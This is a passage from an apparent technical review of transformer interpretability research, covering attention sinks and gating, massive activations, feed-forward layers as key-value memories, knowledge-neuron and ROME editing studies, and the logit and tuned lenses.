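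Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's vectors when they removed the start marker. They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, expecting larger models to need more protection. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 45.97% of heads gave the start marker more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The share was 73.49% in the 70-billion model and 78.29% in the 405-billion model. The paper's introduction describes the 78.29% as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a share of heads.

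The comparison fits their explanation, but larger models might also have more specialised heads, each of which applies less often.

Another experiment varied the first token in the training of models with about 120 million parameters. When a start marker always came first in training, 90.84% of heads had a sink on it. Removing the marker afterwards reduced this to 0.05% and raised the error from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without start markers formed sinks on whatever token came first, in 65.15% of heads, and had an error of 2.70. Sinks therefore don't require a start marker, but a model trained with one can come to depend on it.

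These results do not show that the damage comes from excessive mixing in particular. It could also come from the redistribution of attention that Xiao and colleagues described in their sliding-window experiments.

The two explanations are compatible on the main point. Limiting mixing is a reason for heads to produce little output, and the softmax constraint explains why they need a sink to do so. In a model with unnormalised sigmoid attention, a head can limit mixing by giving every token a small weight. But Barbero and colleagues also call sinks necessary for learning to use long contexts well. The sink-free models of Gu and colleagues are evidence against this claim if it means that the sinks themselves are necessary, but those models were small and trained on texts of only 2,048 tokens.

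The evidence on context length is also mixed. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on 128 tokens at a time, and many more in models trained on longer texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models and found sinks in 42.1% of heads with a maximum length of 256 tokens and in 46.0% with 4,096. When they left the first 1,024 positions out of the training objective, the share fell to 13.0%. They concluded that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by keeping attention away from distant ones. The two studies used different model sizes and shortest lengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that longer contexts always lead to stronger sinks.

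### Extreme values in BERT and in decoders

Researchers studying BERT and researchers studying decoders also found a few extremely large values inside their models. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified a few coordinates with unusually large layer-normalisation weights in most layers, which they called outlier dimensions. BERT-base has two among its 768 coordinates. Setting the normalisation weights for these two to zero changed only 48 numbers, but raised the error on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen coordinates raised it only to 2.31.

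Kovaleva and colleagues found similar outlier dimensions in several other models. In a large version of GPT-2, disabling one raised the error only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six made the model's perplexity more than 300 times higher. The researchers did not know why these outlier dimensions form.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and co-authors described massive activations in decoders, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. These tokens are usually the first token or punctuation, and they tend to be sinks as well. Sun and colleagues traced the connection in Llama and Qwen models:

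1. An early feed-forward layer adds very large values to a few coordinates of the first token's vector. Almost any token can trigger this if it comes first. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary did.
2. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, until a late layer cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.
3. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The large values dominate the length, so the other coordinates shrink almost to zero. For example, the vectors (3000, 4, −2) and (3000, −5, 1) become nearly identical.
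4. Each head therefore computes nearly the same key for every such token. Training can adjust the head's queries to match this key, whatever the text is about.

BERT's outlier dimensions are an inexact counterpart to massive activations, which affect only a few tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions for up to 95% of tokens. This isn't surprising, since the normalisation weights they studied apply to every token.

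*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports a closer match. In layers 10 and 11 of BERT, more than 97% of the extreme values in the feed-forward output before normalisation occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. The coordinate with the most extreme values was 180, whereas the two outlier dimensions that Kovaleva and colleagues found were 308 and 381. The two papers may therefore have found partly different phenomena in the same model.

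Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the extreme values come from heads that leave a token's vector almost unchanged. Such a head has to give nearly all its attention to tokens with short value vectors. Softmax can give a token a weight of exactly zero only if another token's score is infinitely higher, so very small weights require large differences between scores. Because normalisation limits these differences, the preceding feed-forward layer has to produce extreme values to create them. Since the weights never quite reach zero, training keeps pushing the extreme values up.

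They tested this by giving heads two easier ways to produce no output. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at zero:

weight = clip((1 − γ) × softmax(s) + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03, any weight below about 0.03 becomes exactly zero. Gated attention instead multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the current token's vector. The table shows each model's performance, with its largest activation in brackets. Lower perplexity is better. OPT is a GPT-type decoder.

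| Model and measure | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, perplexity | 4.49 (735) | 4.39 (21.5) | 4.45 (39.2) |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | 15.84 (340) | 16.29 (63.2) | 15.55 (8.7) |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 80.75% (359) | 80.89% (73.7) | 81.01% (79.8) |

The extreme values shrank in all three models, which supports the proposed cause. Earlier work on [SEP] in BERT lacked this kind of evidence, which comes from changing the model rather than observing it. However, the experiment measured extreme values, not the total attention to [SEP]. Clipped softmax also made OPT's predictions worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why.

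### Models designed to avoid sinks

If extreme values produce sinks in current decoders, removing the values might also remove the sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models that each differed from a standard model in one respect.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
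| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| First 1,024 positions left out of the training objective | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A gate for each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| A gate for each head, dependent on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Sinks can evidently form without massive activations, and massive activations can grow very large while sinks become rare. Current models produce sinks through the four steps above, but other mechanisms are possible.

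A fixed gate made little difference to the sinks, while a gate that responds to the current vector removed most of them. Sinks therefore seem to let a head turn on or off depending on the text, as with the head that Guo and colleagues found to be active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. Qiu and co-authors had already used gates to reduce sinks in large language models in 2025. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar effect on extreme values in Pythia-410M, where the largest activation was 17,536 without a gate and 378 with one.

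Not every gate removes sinks. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that 124-million-parameter models with only a gate kept a first-token sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors lowered the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Whether a gate removes the sink probably depends on where it acts and what information it uses.

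A more direct solution is to add a learned sink term to the softmax:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here b is a number the model learns. If b is 0, this is the same as adding 1 to the denominator. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the learned term reduced attention to the first token to 0.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has such a term, which takes 34% to 48% of the attention. This model still has unneeded attention, but it no longer has to go to a token in the text.

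In most of these experiments, the altered models predicted text about as well as the standard ones. Some did slightly worse. For example, a gate raised the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from 12.13 to 12.21. The changes may also have benefits that average prediction error does not reveal. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found that a gate raised recall of information in the first quarter of a text from 20.6% to 35.7%, while recall from the last quarter hardly changed. The models in these comparisons are much smaller than the largest Llama, so sinks may still have advantages at the largest Llama's scale.

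### Implications for the four views

The experiments suggest that sinks result from the transformer's design, since sinks largely disappeared when attention weights no longer had to add up to one. The training data can determine which token becomes the sink.

The function that sinks perform could plausibly still be universal, even though the attention pattern is not. Separately trained networks may all need some way to silence a head, and those without sinks can do it with a gate, an extra key or uniformly small weights. One test would be to check whether gates close on the same inputs that lead ordinary heads to attend to a sink.

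It is hard to attribute these results to misleading attention maps. Researchers first noticed the pattern in those maps, but Bondarenko and colleagues predicted that gates would shrink extreme values, which they could measure without the maps.

Gates work in both BERT and OPT, which also suggests that the two communities found the same phenomenon rather than two similar ones. The evidence that outlier dimensions and massive activations are the same phenomenon is weaker, because they affect different numbers of tokens. The evidence for sinks would be stronger if researchers trained BERT with unnormalised attention and measured how much attention still went to [SEP].

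## Whether feed-forward layers work as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers don't need a sink, because their coefficients don't have to add up to one. In 2020, Geva and colleagues proposed that these layers work as memories in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the text and adds information about what is likely to come next. Part of this claim follows from the layer's formula, so it would hold even for a layer with random weights. The rest depends on the weights learned in training, and the evidence for it is uneven.

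### How the formula resembles a memory

A feed-forward layer computes FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ. Some neural networks older than the transformer contain a key-value memory with nearly the same formula:

M(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(x · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(x · kⱼ)

The memory compares x with every key and returns an average of the values, in which the best matches count most. The only difference is that the memory uses softmax where the feed-forward layer uses f. Suppose a layer has three neurons and x · k is 2, −1 and 0.5. The results are

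- feed-forward layer with ReLU: 2v₁ + 0.5v₃
- key-value memory: 0.786v₁ + 0.039v₂ + 0.175v₃

The first value dominates both.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, used this resemblance before Geva and colleagues did. They removed the feed-forward layers from a transformer and gave each attention head extra keys and values, called persistent vectors, that it could attend to along with the text. (Gu and colleagues later used a similar extra key, with a value of zero, to draw attention away from the first token.) On one character-by-character text prediction test, a model with 114 million parameters did almost as well as an ordinary transformer with 209 million, at 1.08 bits per character compared with 1.07. The model did poorly without the persistent vectors.

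A memory can therefore replace a feed-forward layer. As Geva and colleagues point out, this shows little about what an ordinary feed-forward layer does. To find out, we have to look at what activates its keys and what its values add.

### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They picked 10 neurons per layer at random, 160 in all. For each neuron, they ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its training data (the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes that best matched the neuron's key. A graduate student in NLP then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

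The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern, depending on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responds to text that ends in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more patterns concerned meaning. One key in layer 13 responds to text that breaks off within a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Another, in layer 16, responds to text about television shows.

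These results are weaker than they look. Only one person judged each key, and a pattern counted if it appeared in just three of 25 sentences. Geva and colleagues argued that three randomly drawn sentences would rarely share a pattern, but the best matches for even a meaningless direction aren't random, because texts with similar vectors tend to rank close together. They did not compare their keys with random directions, the control that Bolukbasi and colleagues later used on BERT.

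The same problem affects the difference between lower and upper layers. If vectors in lower layers mostly reflect the last word and those in upper layers the topic, any direction, not just a key, would show the same trend. In a further test on 1,600 keys, removing the last word of a text changed its match with a key less in upper layers than in lower ones. That result doesn't depend on human judgement, but it could also reflect the vectors in each layer rather than the keys.

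### What the values add

Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. If a neuron's key detects a pattern and its value predicts what follows, the value should give a high score to the word that comes next in texts that activate the key. For each key, Geva and colleagues took the text that activated it most strongly and checked whether the next word was the value's highest-scoring word.

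In layers 1 to 10, the two words almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rose, reaching 3.5%. That is almost 9,000 times better than chance, since a word chosen at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would be right 0.0004% of the time. But chance is a very easy baseline to beat. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English, so always guessing it might do just as well as the values. Comparing each value with the text for a different key would have been a stricter control.

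The evidence is much better for some individual neurons. One value in layer 15 favours "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that its key matched best. One of those texts ended in "owing in large". The word "part" isn't common enough to explain such a high rate. Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 values that favoured their top word most strongly, nearly all in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the 50 best-matching texts continued with the value's top word. So a minority of neurons clearly pair a pattern with its continuation, but the typical neuron may not.

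Geva and colleagues then looked at how the values combine. A typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. They tested 4,000 texts that the model had not seen in training. In each of the 16 layers, the top word of the layer's whole output differed from the top word of every individual value for at least about 68% of the texts.

This is the paper's most solid number, because it requires no human judges and some of the remaining matches may be coincidences. In 60% of the cases where a value did agree with the layer, the word was very common, such as "the" or "of". The comparison covers only top words, so it does not show how different the full rankings are, but it does count against the idea that a layer looks up one stored answer. The layer's prediction usually comes from the sum of many values.

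### Neurons that write directly to the output

A neuron's direct effect on the prediction is easy to calculate. Let e be the row of the output matrix for some word, v the neuron's value and m its coefficient on the current text. Leaving out layer normalisation, the neuron changes the word's logit by

m (e · v)

This multiplies the word's probability by exp(m (e · v)), before the softmax rescales all the probabilities. If m is 2 and e · v is 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. For another word with e · v = −0.5, it is about 0.37. The dot product is fixed after training and shows which words the neuron promotes, while m depends on the text. The formula leaves out any indirect effect the neuron has through later layers, which also receive its output.

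*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used this to study values in the same 16-layer model and in GPT-2. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring words for each of 10 values per layer and tried to find a concept that at least four of the words shared. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

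In the 16-layer model, 55.1% of the value vectors' top words belonged to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The study of keys had no comparable control. Nearly two thirds of the values' top words in GPT-2 fitted no concept, but the task was difficult, and Geva and colleagues think the students missed some concepts.

Concepts appeared in every layer, including the lower layers, where the earlier paper had found almost no agreement between a value's top word and the next word. The two results are compatible because a value that favours food words can help predict "soup" even if "soup" is not its top word.

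The 2022 paper also revised a suggestion Geva and colleagues had made in 2020, that a feed-forward layer might veto the top-ranked word. It examined the ten largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. On average, these raised the logit of a word moving into first place by 1.3 but barely changed the logit of the word it replaced, so the replaced word usually lost first place because other words gained. Results for the 16-layer model were less clear, with averages close to zero in both cases. In the last few layers of both models, some neurons did strongly lower the top-ranked word's logit.

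To test whether values have the effects that their top words suggest, Geva and colleagues found ten values in GPT-2 that favour words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Ten values selected by an automatic toxicity rating lowered the share only to 52.7%, which suggests that the choice of values matters. The experiment shows what these neurons can do when forced on, but not how much they influence GPT-2 in normal use.

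Circuits research reached a similar result from the opposite direction, starting with a word and searching for the neuron responsible for predicting it. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) examines how GPT-2 predicts whether "a" or "an" comes next, which depends on a word the model has not yet produced. Miller and Neo used activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one text into a run on another. They patched each neuron in turn and measured the effect on the logit of "an".

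Miller and Neo found one neuron in GPT-2 Large that was crucial for predicting "an". Its weights also matched the embedding of "an", so its output directly raises that word's score. They then used this match to find other neurons that predict a specific token.

The two approaches complement each other. Geva and colleagues read many values and intervened on a few, while Miller and Neo identified a neuron by intervention and then found that its weights were consistent with its effect. Miller and Neo explained the neuron's value better than its key, because they did not fully explain how the model predicts that a word starting with a vowel is coming.

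This overlap is more lopsided than the one on attention heads. Elhage and colleagues said little about feed-forward layers, which their small models lacked. The "an" neuron is a single case, and it came after the two papers by Geva and colleagues. The communities were also no longer separate by then, since the 2022 paper cites Elhage and colleagues for the idea of a stream that layers read and update.

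### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Both papers by Geva and colleagues studied decoders and left BERT for later work. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used the idea of key-value memories to look for neurons in BERT-base that express particular facts. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is [blank]" and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". To do this, they raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up the gradients from each step.

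A neuron that scores highly on one sentence might be responding only to its wording, so Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. The number of neurons per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five.

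The table shows the effects of altering these neurons. In the first two rows, the comparison neurons were the most active ones, and in the last row they were chosen at random.

| Change to BERT | Measure | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Change in probability of the right answer | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Double the activations | Change in probability of the right answer | +31.2% | −1.3% |
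| Rewrite the values to favour a new answer | Facts for which BERT gave the new answer | 34.4% | 0% |

The neurons affect the answers. But with all of them turned off, the right answer kept about 71% of its probability on average, so other parts of BERT must also contribute.

The last row is weaker evidence that the neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each value and added eight times the embedding of the new one. Any neuron active on the right sentence would then push BERT towards the new answer, even if it held no information about the old one before the edit.

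Dai and colleagues also tested the keys, using sentences from the web. The knowledge neurons for a fact had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both names in the fact, with the second one masked, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first. For the capital of Ireland, the neurons responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital and weakly to one that called it an iconic destination. These keys evidently respond to more than the name "Ireland". But Dai and colleagues selected the neurons for their effect on facts, so the results are little evidence about a typical neuron in BERT.

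### Whether facts are stored where edits work

If feed-forward layers store facts in particular places, finding a fact should help researchers change it. Meng and colleagues developed two methods in 2022 that seemed to support this. Causal tracing locates a fact, and ROME changes it by editing the weights of one feed-forward layer.

Causal tracing first adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, for example "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows which city it is in. It then restores the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

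tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect would be about 0.43.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and ROME on 652 facts that the decoder GPT-J completes correctly. If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

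ROME edits achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in layer 6, and more than 96% in every other layer tested except the last. Because edit success varied so little within most layers, causal tracing had little to predict. But success across so many layers also supports the main conclusion of Hase and colleagues, that a successful edit does not show where a fact was stored. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information. Their results undermine one argument that facts are localised, but they do not show that feed-forward layers don't store facts.

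Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether "knowledge" is the right word. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for plural determiners ("these", "those") and another for singular ones ("this", "that"). Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that they had not used to find the neuron.

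It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons also had little effect, changing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner.

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. The edits nearly always worked on the sentence they targeted but carried over poorly to related ones. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", yet still called Rome the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

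The Rome example is weak evidence against the memory reading. A key-value memory works in one direction, so a key that responds to "Canada" need not respond to a sentence that begins with "Rome". The toothache example is stronger evidence, at least against the idea that the edited layer recognises meanings, because a key for the concept of toothache should also respond to "tooth pain". Both examples fit a memory whose keys respond to fairly specific wording.

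Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing has limits, but object to their broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change its behaviour. They argue that researchers have focused too much on feed-forward layers and need to study whole circuits, including attention.

### Keys and values in newer models

Many recent models use a feed-forward layer with a gate. The coefficient of neuron i is then

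mᵢ = (x · gᵢ) × Swish(x · kᵢ)

where gᵢ is a second learned vector and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The output is still a sum of weighted values, but each weight now depends on two matches with the input. It can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron suppresses the words that its value favours. A description of such a neuron has to cover both vectors and the sign of the coefficient.

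*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reports a small test of this kind of neuron, in which one author examined the ten texts that most activated each of 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Eight neurons responded to a concept and six to a surface feature such as a particular word. The other 36 showed no clear pattern. Geva and colleagues, by contrast, reported a pattern for every key, but they accepted patterns shared by as few as three of 25 texts, and their model was smaller and had no gates.

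The paper also used a language model to describe what activates each neuron, then predict from that description when the neuron would be active on other texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored an average of 0.710 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.679 for a version with random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.751 and 0.656. By this measure, training makes the keys only slightly easier to describe.

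## Reading intermediate layers as predictions over the vocabulary

Multiplying a neuron's value by the output matrix shows which words the neuron promotes. Doing the same with the whole residual stream after a given layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In August 2020 a blogger tried this on GPT-2, and in October three academics did something similar with BERT. Both reported readable predictions before the last layer. Their methods differed in ways that affect how closely the findings match, and neither showed whether the model uses those words.

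### The logit lens

After a given layer, each token position has a vector h in the residual stream. The later layers add their updates to h, so the model's final scores are

logits = norm(h + later updates) W

where W is the output matrix and norm is the layer normalisation just before it. The logit lens leaves out the updates:

logit lens = norm(h) W

To apply the method, one runs the model on a text, saves h at some position, normalises it, multiplies it by W and applies the usual softmax. This needs no training because W is already part of the model.

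The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first layers often produced nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers produced predictions that were wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, one of them produced "million". The final layer produced a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". After "an aut", an intermediate layer produced "oreceptor", but the model's final output was the correct "oregressive". In most cases, the final prediction ranked near the top by the middle layers, and the remaining layers refined the order and the probabilities. These observations come from a handful of passages, though an accompanying notebook lets readers try others.

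The lens also seemed to show that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. One might expect early layers to resemble the current token and late layers the next one, with a gradual change in between. Instead, after a single layer the vector looked more like the final prediction than like the input. This impression rested on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a distribution q differs from a distribution p:

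KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison, so it is not a distance. For example, if one distribution gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61 in one direction and 0.64 in the other. The original plots compared every layer with the final output, so they could not show how far each layer had moved from the input.

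After two readers raised the problem, nostalgebraist added plots that compared each layer with the input. These still showed a jump after the first layer, but a much smaller one. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the rare word "plasma" was very well preserved. The input therefore fades quickly in GPT-2 but does not vanish, which fits better with the gradual decline that Voita and colleagues estimated for a next-word model.

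Another example shows that the lens reads only one position at a time. In a text that contained "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. An induction head would explain this. Until such a head copies the word to the current position, the information is at the earlier "plasma", and a lens applied to the current position can't detect it.

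### Trained output heads for BERT

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, investigated which layers of BERT-base contain facts, using sentences such as "The capital of Germany is [blank]". BERT's output head had been trained only on vectors from the last layer, so they trained a new head for each of the 12 layers and kept the rest of BERT fixed. Each head started as a copy of the original and was trained to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text.

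Accuracy rose with depth, most steeply after layer 8. For most kinds of fact, the last layer did at least as well as any other, but it missed some individual facts that an earlier layer got right. For example, given "Rocky Balboa was born in [blank]", the head for layer 10 correctly predicted "Philadelphia", which dropped to rank 26 in the last layer.

Wallat and colleagues counted a fact as present if any of the 12 heads gave the right answer. By this measure, intermediate layers contributed 17% to 60% of the facts found. The highest shares came from versions of BERT trained further on other tasks, such as answering questions. For BERT itself, the share was 18% on the largest collection of facts and about a third on three others. On the collection about people's births and deaths, for instance, the last layer was right 10% of the time, and at least one layer was right 15% of the time.

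Some of this gain may be luck, because 12 attempts at a question will usually produce more right answers than one. Training 12 separate heads on the last layer and pooling their answers would give a fairer comparison. The Rocky Balboa example also doesn't show that BERT encoded the answer in an earlier layer and then lost it, since a head might favour Philadelphia for other reasons, such as a tendency to predict large American cities.

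The logit lens is an untrained projection that tests whether a vector is already in a form the model's own output step can decode. A trained head tests whether a new classifier can extract the answer, whatever the vector's form. Such a head is a probe, and with about 24 million weights it can learn associations from its own training text. In the early and middle layers, heads that started from random weights did about as well as copies of BERT's original head. The results for those layers therefore depend on what the new heads learned, and are weak evidence of whether the original head could have decoded the same vectors.

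BERT's output head makes a direct comparison even harder. Leaving out constant terms, the two kinds of model compute their scores as follows:

- GPT: norm(h) W
- BERT: norm(GELU(hM)) W

M is another learned matrix, and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. BERT applies this non-linear step even to the last layer's vector before multiplying it by the output matrix. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2 as its main model partly for this reason. The closest BERT equivalent of the logit lens would apply the complete original head, without retraining, to every layer.

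So the two findings from 2020 match only loosely. GPT-2's middle layers contain predictions in the format of the model's output, while BERT's contain information that a trained head can use to make predictions.

### How a rotation defeats the lens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and vectors of two numbers. The output vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "car". A word's score is the dot product of its output vector with the state in the residual stream. The table shows the scores for a state of (0.5, 0.2) and for the same state rotated by 90 degrees.

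| State | "cat" | "dog" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The lens decodes the original state as "cat" and the rotated one as "dog". The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original state exactly. If a later layer rotates the state back, the model will predict "cat", and the lens's output of "dog" will have been wrong.

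The logit lens fails when a middle layer uses different directions from those used at the end of the same model. Two training runs may also differ by a rotation, but the lens still works in that case because the rotation applies to the output matrix too.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 with its representations rotated differently in each layer, and suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the residual stream unchanged. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ten changes of 0.1 have a total squared size of 0.1, while a single change of 1 has a squared size of 1. Neither reason guarantees that the directions stay the same across layers, and in some models they evidently do not.

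### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked poorly on several decoders released after GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current input token. This is nearly the opposite of GPT-2, where the input token disappears from the predictions, so neither pattern holds for decoders in general.

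The lens also assigned too much probability to some words regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over many texts differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues gave two explanations. The logit lens replaces all later updates with zero, but those updates may have an average that is far from zero, and the model may rely on it. The directions in which the stream stores information also change gradually from layer to layer, as in the rotation example. They therefore gave each layer a learned matrix A and a learned vector b:

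tuned lens = norm(hA + b) W

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates, and A translates the layer's directions into those of the last layer. In the example, A would be a 90-degree rotation in the opposite direction, which turns (−0.2, 0.5) back into (0.5, 0.2), and b would be zero. Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. On decoders with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and was less biased towards particular words.

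Like BERTnesia, the tuned lens trains something for each layer while the model's own weights stay fixed, but it has no non-linear step before the normalisation and keeps the model's own output matrix. For vectors of BERT-base's size, A would have about 590,000 weights, compared with 24 million in a BERTnesia head. The tuned lens also learns to predict the model's final output, right or wrong, whereas BERTnesia's heads learn to predict the correct word.

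A tuned lens's predictions can still differ from the model's final output on unusual inputs. Halawi and co-authors had given decoders a series of examples with wrong answers and found that intermediate predictions were often more accurate than final ones. Belrose and colleagues found the same in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell to chance. As with "Philadelphia" in BERT, a better answer could be read from an earlier layer, but here the misleading examples caused the later change.

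Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. They searched for directions that strongly affected the lens, then removed each one by replacing the vector's coordinate along that direction with its average. In layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's effect on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model's output. They found no direction that was important for the lens but not for the model.

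They then replaced the content of the ten most important directions with content from another text, and checked whether this changed the lens's prediction and the model's prediction in similar ways. In Pythia-160M, the changes were more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and they became more similar in later layers.

These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends on information the model ignores, but they do not show that the word the lens displays is a step in the model's computation. If an early layer contains clues to the final answer, the lens can learn to predict the answer from them before the model has computed it.

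### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

If the output matrix can interpret the residual stream, it may also interpret the weights that read from the stream and write to it. Elhage and colleagues had done this for attention heads in very small models, and Geva and colleagues for feed-forward values. Dar and colleagues extended it to all the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2 Medium. Let E be a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Then

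- a feed-forward key k or value v becomes a list of token scores, kE or vE
- an attention head's combined query-key or value-output matrix M becomes a table of scores for pairs of tokens, EᵀME

No text has to pass through the model, so the results do not depend on which examples are chosen. They show what a component would respond to or write, but not how often it does so on real text.

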